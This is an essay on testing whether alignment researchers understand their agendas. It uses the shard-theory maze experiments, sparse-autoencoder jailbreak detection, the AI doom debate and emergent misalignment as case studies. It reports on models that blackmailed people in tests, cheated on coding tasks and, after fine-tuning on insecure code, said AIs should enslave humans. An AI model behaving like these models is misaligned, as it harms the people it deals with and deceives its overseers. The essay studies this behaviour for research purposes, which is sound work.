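Alignment researchers talk about cruxes more often than falsifiers. A crux is a claim that would lead someone to act differently if they changed their mind about it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave several of his own in a talk to students at Stanford in January 2020. One was that artificial general intelligence would be a very big deal if it appeared in a world like today's. Another was that it could plausibly arrive within 50 years, before anything else equally disruptive. He also thought people could do useful technical work on it in advance.

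He gave about a 70% chance that it would arrive within 50 years, and said he would rethink his life plans if he learned that it could not. He would also give AI safety a lower priority if he expected whole-brain emulation (running a scanned human brain on a computer) to come sooner.

Some cruxes are close to being falsifiers. Shlegeris noticed that his claim about general intelligence being a big deal depends on its price, which people could measure. He thought human-level work would hardly change the world at $500,000 an hour but would have wild effects at $10 an hour. A crux about timing needs an earlier sign to stand in for it, because nobody can observe in 2020 that something will fail to happen by 2070. Other cruxes concern values, or whether the researcher is any good at the work, and may have little to do with the agenda's assumptions.

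An observation can also count heavily against an assumption without changing what anyone does. A doctoral student two months from finishing her thesis on autoencoders will finish it regardless of the probe results. It helps to ask an applicant both what observation would count against the assumption and what she would then do differently. If she says a result would be devastating but can't think of anything she would change, she may not have connected the assumption to the reason for doing the work.

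### The mouse, the cheese and shard theory

One group of alignment researchers asked the public to predict their results before publishing them. They were testing shard theory, an account of what trained agents end up wanting. According to the theory, rewarding an agent produces several learned influences on its decisions, called shards, rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. Each shard is strongest in situations like those where the agent earned its rewards. On a rival view, a well-trained agent has something closer to a single objective that it plans for.

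The agent was a neural network that took an overhead image of a maze as input and steered a mouse through it. Other researchers had trained it by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. In the tests the cheese could be anywhere, so the mouse often came to a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top-right corner. The group called this fork a decision square.

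Alex Turner (2023), writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, gave readers these facts and a list of questions. He and his team had already written down their own predictions separately, and he promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. He also said that nobody should think worse of a person who predicts wrongly than of one who doesn't try. Most questions asked for a credence, a probability from 0 to 100%, that a statement was true. For example:

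- Halfway through the network, a linear probe can recover the cheese's position with more than 70% accuracy.
- The team will conclude that the network combines at least two sub-policies, one roughly pursuing the cheese and one the corner.
- By editing at most 0.01% of the activations (or 0.1%, 1% or 10%), the team can easily send the mouse to a range of chosen places in at least 75% of mazes.
- The network has a single objective that it plans for, or several goals that depend on context, or something weirder than either. These three credences had to add up to 100%.

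The questions are specific, but some test shard theory better than others. A mouse whose only goal was getting the cheese would also need to know where the cheese is, so successfully probing for the cheese's location wouldn't favour either view. To fix this, one reader suggested writing down what you expect if a particular assumption holds and what you expect if it doesn't. Otherwise, the reader warned, people can explain away a wrong prediction and keep whichever assumptions they are most attached to. This is the Duhem–Quine problem again, and the two-part format would suit an examiner.

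In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported that the mouse reached the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes with a decision square. They used four distances to predict whether it would reach the cheese, and were right 83.3% of the time on new mazes. In the table, a negative coefficient means that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows.

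| Distance | Coefficient | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | −2.786 | The strongest factor, and it held up in later analysis |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | −1.084 | The team thought this one was obvious, and it held up |
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | −0.623 | Turner singled this out in advance, but later evidence for it was weak |
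| Decision square to top-right corner, in a straight line | +1.326 | The team expected a negative sign, and later judged the factor a statistical artefact |

The third row is the closest the project comes to a real falsifier. If an agent simply pursues its reward as quickly as possible, its behaviour should depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not the straight-line distance. Turner expected straight-line distance to matter too, and testing this was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the work began. Finding no such effect would have counted against his reasoning.

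The effect appeared, but in a second batch of 10,000 runs, straight-line distance to the cheese was not predictive in some of the regressions, and the team described the evidence for it as weak in its follow-up. Shard theory did better on the strongest factor, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. An agent that only counted steps would have no obvious reason to care about that distance, while shard theory suggests that the cheese should matter more in places like those where the mouse found it in training.

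The team also found that it could often draw the mouse towards a chosen spot by changing a single activation, most reliably in the upper right of the maze. Turner admits that he was too excited to write down a prediction before trying this. A reader asked why the team called this part of the mouse's motivation when it might just be the network's belief about where the cheese is. The objection is fair, because changing that belief would also redirect a mouse with a single goal.

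### How the posted predictions fared

Readers got some of the behaviour right. One expected the mouse to head for the corner unless it came within about five squares of the cheese, and thought straight-line distance would matter but path distance would not. In the team's analysis, path distance had the larger coefficient. Another reader put 90% on the mouse being more likely to take cheese closer to the corner, which turned out to be the strongest factor. The same reader put only 35% on a decision square near the corner making the mouse more likely to take the cheese. That guess looked better than the team's own at first, but its success meant little once the factor turned out to be an artefact.

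Some predictions were hard to score. One reader was 75% confident that the team could not get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time by editing less than 10% of the activations. When the reader later asked, the team estimated off the cuff that it had succeeded 50% of the time for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, by changing about 11 of the 32,768 activations. The prediction seems wrong about the top left and right about the bottom right, but nobody had run the statistics.

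Another reader put 80% on the network having learned a single objective, but the team concluded that it had not. However, the team favoured shard theory and was judging its own question. It also admitted that it had no answers to some of the questions, and that it had included a few so that the list wouldn't give its findings away.

The reasons readers gave were probably more useful for testing understanding than their credences. The reader who expected the five-square rule explained it by the network's design, which applies the same filters everywhere in the picture. That reader also described two long branches that both end in the top right, and suggested swapping the cheese between them to see whether the network could plan a route. Someone who knew only the vocabulary of shard theory would have trouble inventing that test.

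### A critic names a test

After the results came out, a critic argued that the network was too weak to provide much evidence about smarter agents. The critic thought that as agents improved, the view that they pursue one goal would predict their behaviour better than shard theory. If somebody trained DreamerV3, a stronger learning algorithm that builds a model of its surroundings, on the same mazes, the critic would bet at even odds that the mouse would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time in tests. They gave about a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time, and offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment.

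This falsifier is specific, and someone could have tested it with existing code. A member of the team replied that they would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%, so the two sides expected different results. If "somewhat surprised" means a 20% probability, a result above 90% would favour the critic by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 to 1, which is helpful but far from decisive.

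It does less well on acceptance. The team member agreed that the experiment was interesting, but said it wouldn't do much to support or weaken shard theory as applied to language models, because companies don't train those models with algorithms like DreamerV3. That may be right, but it would have been better to settle this first, since a critic could spend weeks producing a result that proponents never thought was important.

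### What the 2025 results did to the sparse autoencoder agenda

In 2025, several groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare latents with, so interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, including Smith, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, used an indirect test. They reasoned that if autoencoders were eventually going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

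They chose to test detecting when a user wants something harmful, a task where they thought autoencoders might have an advantage. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The team trained its detectors on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe can use every activation, so it might rely on accidental features of the training prompts. The team expected a detector limited to a few autoencoder latents to be less prone to this mistake.

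They ran the experiments on Gemma 2, an open model, in its version with 9 billion parameters:

- The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A single latent couldn't even fit the training prompts.
- About 20 latents could fit them, and also worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.
- Training the autoencoder further on chat text closed only about half the gap.
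- An ordinary probe did significantly worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had thrown away relevant information.

The extra training on chat text is a good example of checking another assumption before blaming the main one. The team suspected that its original autoencoders had been trained on too little real conversation, which turned out to be only part of the explanation.

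Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from many more datasets. Autoencoders sometimes outperformed other methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a collection of those methods did not consistently improve results. Smith and colleagues had found one clear use for latents, which was exposing accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such problems with simpler tools.

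These results count directly against the fourth assumption, that an autoencoder's concepts are more useful for safety work than simpler tools. They are weaker evidence about the third. Smith and colleagues note that harmful intent may not be one of the model's basic concepts. In that case, the autoencoder could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Alternatively, harmful intent may be a basic concept that the autoencoder missed.

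Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thinks the experiment instead tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which isn't really a claim about autoencoders. He expects that even a perfect autoencoder might not make a detector generalise much better. If he is right, the prediction never followed from the third assumption, and an applicant who used it as a falsifier for that assumption would lose the first mark.

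A member of the DeepMind team answered that the change of mind had come from more than this one experiment. Other attempts had failed too, autoencoders had many known defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. If autoencoders were as good as people hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". This is a reasonable reply to the Duhem–Quine problem. Each failure can be explained away on its own, but the explanations become less believable together unless the failures all have the same cause.

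A reader in the same discussion proposed a better test of the third assumption, which is to use latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse, because the model's own concepts should matter more there. If the model has a concept that overlaps heavily with harmful intent but isn't quite the same, latents could capture that concept perfectly and still do worse than a probe on a dataset that people labelled.

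| Assumption | What the 2025 results suggest | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concepts are directions | Linear probes detected harmful intent very well | Mildly supported for this concept, though a probe may be combining several |
| 2. More concepts than neurons, few active at once | Little | Much as before |
| 3. Autoencoders recover the model's own concepts | Reconstructions lost relevant information, and latents had known defects | Doubtful in its strong form. Smith and colleagues aren't sure that a single true set of concepts exists |
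| 4. They do safety work better than simpler tools | Probes won when researchers knew what to look for | Looks false for detecting known concepts, and still open for discovering unknown ones |
| 5. This holds for the strongest models | Little, since Gemma 2 is small | Still open |

### Discovery and the turn to pragmatic interpretability

Proponents can reply that detecting harmful intent was never the best use for autoencoders, because the researchers already knew what they wanted to find. In the discussion with Marks, the DeepMind team member agreed that finding unknown concepts "remains promising", but said this was a weaker claim than the original hope for a complete and crisp account of a model's concepts.

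Lakatos would judge this reply by whether it leads to new predictions that come true. One such prediction is that people using autoencoders will find a hidden problem in a model more often than people who spend the same time using other tools. A researcher could plant the problem so that the right answer is known. Marks and his colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams look for a model's hidden objective, and he reports that simply searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to autoencoders. This doesn't refute the reply, but it gives proponents a stronger method to outperform.

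Marks has a different reason for using autoencoders. He thinks about 35% of the expected value of interpretability comes from discovering unanticipated problems, and more comes from overseeing a model's thinking when nobody has data that isolates the part they care about. For example, a model that judges people's occupations from their biographies may rely on gender. He and his colleagues used autoencoders to remove the latents related to gender without any examples labelled by gender. Later work found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems, although he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Evidence that autoencoders fail to discover unanticipated problems would barely count against his version of the agenda, so an examiner should first ask which version the applicant means.

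Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of research on improving autoencoders, though they still recommended using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour. Later in 2025, DeepMind's team described a wider move to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would start from problems that matter for making AI safe, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and prefer simple methods where they worked. Completely reverse-engineering a model was no longer its guiding aim, but it still aimed to use a model's internals for safety. The 2025 results had reversed one of the team's cruxes, a claim that had been directing its work.

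### When the assumptions are about future systems

A falsifier is much harder to find for an agenda whose assumptions concern AI far more capable than people. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of having none. The three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and were responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that training AI with anything like current methods will produce systems with alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they become powerful enough.

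Barnett and colleagues want a theory that makes testable predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from the superintelligence itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could dismiss anyone's friendliness this way. A coworker who brings in home-made biscuits might be generous or planning to poison the office, but without specific evidence the poisoning theory is implausible.

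The evidence in the book's online appendix includes a model that blackmailed people in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory of alien drives predicts this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues say that blackmail and cheating are very human, so the examples favour a theory of human drives. Both sides claim the same observations as support after the fact. Neither side in this exchange names a kind of misbehaviour that one theory makes much more likely than the other, so an examiner could ask an applicant to name one.

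If misbehaviour counts in favour of a theory, good behaviour has to count at least a little against it. Suppose someone is 50% confident in the theory of alien drives and thinks there is a 20% chance that a test will catch a model blackmailing people. If catching one would raise her confidence to 60%, then not catching one should lower it to 47.5%, because

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 47.5% = 50%.

The drop is small, so Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely while counting the bad behaviour as evidence.

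In one reply defending their view, a reader of the essay said that getting better at aligning weak models doesn't affect the main problem, which is that people must succeed on the first attempt with a system that could defeat them. Barnett and colleagues dispute that there will be a sharp line between systems that could defeat people and systems that couldn't. They think AI systems will probably go through a long stage of being hard to control but unable to take over. This disagreement is partly testable because it concerns how quickly capabilities grow and whether people can fix what goes wrong along the way.

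An older argument on an AI safety forum was about whether it is fair to criticize a theory for making no distinctive early predictions. A critic said that anyone whose theory gives a 99% chance of doom should be able to make some unusual predictions about what happens first. A defender compared the situation to a dog in a burning room. Someone who expects the dog to die predicts that the fire will spread and the room will get hotter. Those predictions can prove wrong, but someone who thinks the dog will somehow survive can make the same ones. The defender added that the optimist has no distinctive early prediction either, so the criticism applies equally to both. The critic answered that if someone predicted an asteroid strike, people would want to know where to look in the sky before moving into bunkers.

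The defender is right that an argument can be sound even if its predictions match its rival's until the end. But the critic's complaint is strong against anyone who is nearly certain, because such confidence seems to require a detailed theory of how training shapes motives, and that theory should make distinctive predictions about today's models. The complaint is much weaker against someone who claims only a 5% risk and urges caution.

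The same charge can be made against Barnett and colleagues, who believe that developers can make AI safe by noticing problems and patching them in later versions. Christiano claims that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. If this became more common as models improved, it would count against Barnett and colleagues' view, and they could say in advance how common it would have to be.

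An applicant who supports an agenda of this kind should try to find an assumption that has testable consequences for earlier systems. Soares's argument for a sharp left turn, for example, rests on the assumption that a system's abilities will spread to new areas while its alignment doesn't. The applicant might predict that successive models will behave worse in areas where they have only recently become capable, and agree to lower her confidence if this doesn't happen over several generations. Soares might answer that the turn comes later and these models are too weak to show it. If she accepts that answer, she can't use bad behaviour by the same models as evidence for the turn.

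### Who gets through

Since 2025, a researcher who has only memorised the arguments has been able to name plenty of observations that would count against the sparse autoencoder agenda. She can say that a probe might detect harmful intent better than a sparse autoencoder does, and she will sound well informed. She struggles when the examiner offers an excuse for that result, such as that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and asks which assumption the excuse protects. A researcher who has only picked up the proponents' style tends to give vague answers like "if it didn't scale", which the examiner can test by asking for a number and a date.

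A researcher who can predict what an agenda's proponents would say, without understanding the agenda, is harder to detect. She knows which results they would accept and which they would explain away, so she does well on the fourth mark. The examiner therefore has to ask her whether the proponents' explanation is any good. As with the other checks, AI-written answers would pass a take-home version.

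A capable researcher may be unable to name an observation that would falsify her agenda. If she is exploring a new area, she may not yet have an assumption firm enough to test. If her agenda is mathematical, she may be waiting for a proof or a counterexample, and no experiment will settle it. She may also have several independent reasons for her view, so that no single result would change her mind much, but she can then describe a set of results that together would. Someone who gives her agenda only a 10% chance of working, and thinks that chance justifies a few years of work, has already taken most of the likely failures into account.

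A researcher who can't name an observation that would count against her agenda should still be able to explain why and describe what would come closest. An examiner learns more from that explanation than from an impressive experiment that she can't connect to any of the agenda's assumptions.

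## Predicting how proponents will react to new results

When Smith and colleagues reported that probes had beaten sparse autoencoders, Marks replied that they had tested a different claim. Someone who understood his reasons for using autoencoders might have predicted that reply. Reaction prediction tests whether a person can make such predictions.

The examiner chooses a result that the agenda's proponents haven't discussed and sends a one-page summary to several of them. Each proponent privately writes down whether the result supports the agenda, counts against it or has no bearing on it, and which assumption determines that verdict. The applicant gets the same summary and has half an hour to give a probability for each verdict and for each assumption the proponents might cite. The proponents have to answer before they see her forecast, because a plausible forecast might persuade them.

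A researcher who has only memorised proponents' replies to old results can't look up their reply to a new one, because they haven't given it yet. This only helps the test if the new result differs from the old ones in a way that could change the replies. Another paper in which probes beat autoencoders at finding a known concept would probably get the same replies as the earlier papers, so a memoriser could predict them.

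A result is more useful for testing if it separates two things that usually go together. Suppose researchers find that an autoencoder's latents predict a model's behaviour on new tasks far better than probes do, but nobody can work out what the latents mean. This supports the assumption that autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, but it ruins the plan to read those concepts as a list of names. A proponent who wants an automatic alarm might be delighted, while one who wants auditors to notice unexpected problems might be disappointed. To predict both reactions, the applicant has to know what each proponent wanted autoencoders for. An examiner can invent a result like this one, as long as the proponents react to it too.

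The prediction alone shows little about whether an applicant understands the agenda. Two applicants might both predict that the 2025 experiment would not change Marks's mind. One predicts this because they think people always defend their favourite tool. The other does so because they noticed that the probe needed labelled examples of harmful prompts, whereas Marks mostly cares about cases where nobody has such examples. Only the second applicant can say what would change his mind, such as a probe that works without labels.

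### Practising on a mentor

Researchers already do something similar with their mentors. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that a researcher list research ideas, have a mentor rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss those they still disagree about after some reflection. He suggests this because properly testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year on whether she chooses good problems. A mentor's ratings are less reliable, but she can get dozens in an afternoon.

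Nanda recommends that before researchers ask a mentor which of two experiments to run, or whether a result is interesting, they predict both the answer and the reasoning behind it. If the prediction is wrong, they find out what the mentor knew or considered that they didn't. He also advises them to repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they have missed.

Suppose a newcomer has a new encoder that lowers reconstruction error at every level of sparsity. She predicts that her mentor will rate the result 8 out of 10, but he rates it 4. He explains that her experiment doesn't show whether the latents are any closer to the model's own concepts. In five minutes, she has learned that she was relying on an assumption he doesn't take for granted.

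Olah uses the mentor's rating as a proxy for whether an idea is good, but the mentor may be wrong. The machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy told him that most of his own mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Olah saw a lot of truth in this, though he warned that people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to tell the story. A newcomer who predicts reactions is forecasting the mentor's opinion, so whether the mentor is right matters only if the newcomer starts treating accurate forecasts as evidence that the agenda will work.

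A newcomer who predicts the same proponent's reactions every week may just be learning about that person. She might notice that he dislikes toy models, for example, and her forecasts would improve without her understanding the agenda any better. She can check this by predicting the reactions of a proponent she has never worked with.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

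BS = (1/N) · Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agenda's proponents say that three results support it and concede that a fourth counts against it. For each result, one forecaster gave a 75% chance that they would claim support, while another changed her forecast depending on the result.

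| Result | Reaction | Always says 75% | Squared error | Changes her forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim support | 75% | 0.0625 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 2 | Claim support | 75% | 0.0625 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | Claim support | 75% | 0.0625 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 4 | Concede | 75% | 0.5625 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.19 | | 0.05 |

Seven-eighths of the difference between the two scores comes from the concession. If the examiner had used only the first three results, the scores would have been 0.06 and 0.04, and a little luck could have reversed their order. The forecaster who always says 75% is perfectly calibrated, since the proponents claimed support three times out of four, but he can't tell which results they will claim as support.

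So the examiner needs some results that proponents are likely to concede, and shouldn't tell the applicant how many there are. Four results are also too few, because someone who picks one at random and marks it down to 30% will pick the right one a quarter of the time.

The examiner can score reasons in the same way by splitting each verdict by reason. Suppose the proponents of autoencoders concede that a result counts against the fourth assumption, that autoencoders do safety work better than simpler tools. Two applicants had each given a 10% chance that the proponents would claim support, 20% that they would call the result irrelevant and 70% that they would concede. If the examiner adds the squared errors for the three verdicts, both applicants score 0.14.

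But one of them had split her 70% into 60% for a concession about the fourth assumption and 10% for one about the third, while the other had done the reverse. With four possible outcomes, their scores are 0.22 and 1.22 (the worst possible score is now 2, because the errors are added rather than averaged). The second applicant expected a concession but didn't know what the proponents would concede.

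### How well researchers predict one another

Nobody seems to have measured how well people predict how an agenda's proponents will react. There is some evidence on the related abilities of guessing researchers' opinions and agreeing with other researchers about proposals.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. His first question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because people didn't do enough technical safety research. The second asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Before publishing the answers, he posted the questions and let readers forecast the results. One reader worked out a forecast for the first question group by group:

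| Answers to the first question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average among people at MIRI | 40% | 70% |
| Average among people who named another employer | 7% | 19% |
| Average of all answers | 14% | 30% |
| Median of all answers | 6% | 20% |

The reader correctly expected MIRI to be much more pessimistic than everyone else, but every number they predicted was far too low. Another forecaster predicted a median of 10%, though their own answer was 20%, the actual median. They would have done better to assume that other people agreed with them.

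Getting the order right was probably the easy part, since MIRI's pessimism was well known and people could predict it without understanding MIRI's arguments. Getting the levels wrong isn't strong evidence of misunderstanding either, because someone can follow an argument for AI risk without knowing whether a colleague would put the risk at 40% or 70% because of it.

The levels also depended on who replied. Another survey around that time asked 75 people about existential catastrophe from AI of any kind, including misuse, and the average answer was 23%. Bensinger's second question covered fewer causes, but the average answer was 40%. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in his survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other, though this probably explains only part of the difference.

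Three years later, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) of AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own views and their guesses about the community's. They recruited nearly all respondents through a forum post and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. Respondents also wrongly predicted that the community would see safety and capabilities research as incompatible, and overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much it valued high intelligence.

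They did much better at guessing which research directions their colleagues found promising. They correctly ranked evaluations and interpretability highest and theoretical work lowest, possibly because researchers can see what their colleagues work on but mostly have to guess at privately held dates. If so, an applicant will find it easier to predict which tool a proponent prefers than whether a new result would make him doubt it.

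Both surveys are now history, and their figures shouldn't be taken as a description of what these groups think in 2026.

More recent evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced safety researchers scored each set alone, rating proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so no one could raise the agreement rate just by persuading their partner.

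| Preferences compared | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, when the researcher was strongly confident | 68% |
| Final benchmark of 92 pairs, with scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other at a rate close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Some of their disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but in other cases one person had misread the proposal. The best AI model, Fable 5, agreed with the final benchmark 60% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

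TASTE measures judgements of proposals, and reactions to results could be quite different. Researchers who share an agenda may agree more about a result that bears on one of its assumptions than safety researchers in general agree about which projects are worth doing. Still, TASTE suggests the examiner shouldn't expect too much from even a very good forecaster.

A simple model shows why. Suppose there is a shared opinion about each pair of proposals, and each researcher independently gives that opinion with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability

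q² + (1 − q)²,

which is 53% when q is about 62%. Someone who knew the shared opinion every time would still match a given researcher only 62% of the time. An examiner can raise that limit by copying part of the TASTE procedure. She lets the proponents discuss each result in pairs before they give a final answer, and drops the results on which they aren't confident.

### Emergent misalignment, a result that experts reportedly didn't expect

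In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. Its 6,000 examples paired simple requests for code with answers that contained security holes and didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. These included, for example, statements that AIs should enslave humans and a dangerous recommendation to a bored user.

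The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, and 6% of the time on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original model gave none on the selected set. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

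Owain Evans, the paper's senior researcher, told Filan (2025) that no theory had led the team to look for this. They had been studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and noticed that a model trained on insecure code gave itself a low score for alignment. Jan Betley wondered whether the score was accurate and started asking the model unrelated questions.

Before releasing the paper, the team also surveyed other researchers to check whether they would have expected the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evans's account of the survey in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Researchers who didn't know the results got a long list of possible outcomes that included the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. Evans says that they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

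The account that Mowshowitz quotes omits how many researchers took part and how they rated the other outcomes, so "highly surprising" is hard to interpret. Cautious people might have said the same about half the list. The paper's preregistered questions were for the model and were not part of this survey. The survey also asked researchers to predict what an experiment would show, which is a different skill from predicting what a proponent will say about the result. An examiner could still use the survey's design, which mixes real results with invented ones. An applicant who sees only one result can guess that it must be interesting, but she can't do that with a mixed list.

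The survey was useful almost immediately, because several people responded to the paper by calling the result obvious. One of them, when Evans told him about the survey, replied that he disagreed with the researchers who had taken it. Another, Colin Fraser, said that he had predicted the result and was surprised anyway. According to Mowshowitz, Fraser had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. That was correct, but it would have been correct for nearly any strange result. A dated forecast with a probability prevents most of these arguments.

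### What researchers said about it

Suppose an applicant had seen the result a day early and had to predict how Yudkowsky and Alex Turner, who had worked on shard theory and was by then at Google DeepMind, would react. She knows Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone and Turner thinks there has been plenty of good news about alignment. She would get both reactions backwards if she went by temperament and predicted that Yudkowsky would call the result bad news and Turner would play it down.

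| Who | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far | A model's good behaviours seem to be tangled together, so developers may get more useful work out of AIs before they turn on people |
| Turner | Bad news | Training on one narrow task had a large effect nobody intended, which suggests that the first stage of training shapes a model's values more than he had thought and that fixing them will cost more |
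| Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models | Unclear | Values do seem to generalise, but changing something that looks harmless might alter a model's whole alignment |

Turner said he had already taken the good news into account, because he knew from earlier work that developers could make models helpful and harmless fairly easily. All he learned from this paper was that training can misfire in ways nobody expects. Yudkowsky already thought that training misfires, but he hadn't expected the good behaviours to be so closely connected. A forecaster therefore has to know both what a proponent would like to be true and what he believed before the result.

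She would have had a better chance of predicting the limits Yudkowsky put on his optimism. He said at once that the result didn't change how he expects things to end. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for his and Soares's book, later called it a positive update, "albeit a minor one", and gave two reasons why it was minor. The direction inside a model that looks like goodness probably only correlates with real goodness, and might, for instance, give too much weight to social consensus. And a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Someone who understood their argument about superintelligence could have worked out both reasons in advance, even if she had got the overall verdict wrong.

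In another exchange, the two sides disagreed about what an assumption means. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any goal. Yo Shavit thought this was a poor description of a model in which insecure code and praise for Nazis go together. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, answered that Shavit was attacking a straw man. The thesis was a reply to people who thought that a clever enough AI would see that its goals were stupid and follow the moral law instead. Shavit agreed that the logical claim was true and said he was objecting to how people now use it. A critic who knew only the slogan would have predicted that defenders of the thesis would be embarrassed.

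Even whether the result surprised a researcher depended on the theory they started with. *Nature* later published a version of the paper, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, along with its referee reports. One referee found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought it was already explained by earlier work, which had found that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, so a narrow dataset might switch off refusal everywhere.

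Mowshowitz had considered and rejected this explanation, because a model that has stopped refusing wouldn't start praising Hitler unprompted. The experiments mostly support him. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) said that the model trained on insecure code still refuses most harmful requests. An applicant would need to know about the refusal direction to forecast the second referee's reaction. To judge whether that reaction was sound, she would also need to know how the model responds to harmful requests.

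### Two explanations and the results that came later

Proponents of two of the early explanations would react differently to later results, so these explanations make good test material. Fraser suggested that GPT-4o's developers had trained it both to write secure code and not to give dangerous advice, and that training it to break one rule taught it to break the others. Evans's explanation is that insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than from a helpful one, so each training example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Since every example is bad, none of them counteracts this effect.

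Fraser proposed a test himself, which was to repeat the experiment on a base model, one that has been through only the first stage of training and so has never been taught the rules. In April 2025, Evans reported that base models became misaligned too. Betley and colleagues later gave figures for two prompt formats, one that labels the model as an assistant and one that labels it as a second user:

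| Base model trained on | Labelled as an assistant | Labelled as a second user |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 58% misaligned | 6% misaligned |
| Secure code | 3% misaligned | 2% misaligned |

An applicant who understands both explanations can predict from this table that Fraser's supporters ought to concede, because a base model has no rules to reverse. She can also predict that Evans's supporters will point to the difference between 58% and 6%, which they would expect if the training had changed the assistant's character in particular. An applicant who had learned only that Evans favours "personas" might predict the second reaction correctly without being able to say which numbers matter.

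A result from June 2026 is harder for Evans's side, because Betley and colleagues had concluded, among other things, that the training data must contain hidden malicious intent to cause misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on harmless data, about aesthetic preferences in one experiment and scatological ones in another. Among their coherent answers to the usual questions, 54 of 918 (5.9%) and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%), respectively, were misaligned. Another group had reported a rate of about 4% after training on explicitly misaligned code.

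Suppose an examiner asks an applicant to forecast how someone who accepts Evans's explanation would respond, having first checked that the proponents who will supply the answers haven't discussed the paper. There are at least three plausible responses:

- He calls it noise. Evans told Filan that training on secure code also produced 1 or 2% misaligned answers, probably because narrow training makes a model slightly random elsewhere. The proponent would want to see the rate after training on equally narrow but boring data.
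- He stretches the explanation. People who share scatological preferences with a stranger may be more likely to break other norms, so the data might still suggest a certain kind of character. This works less well for aesthetic preferences.
- He concedes that malicious intent isn't necessary.

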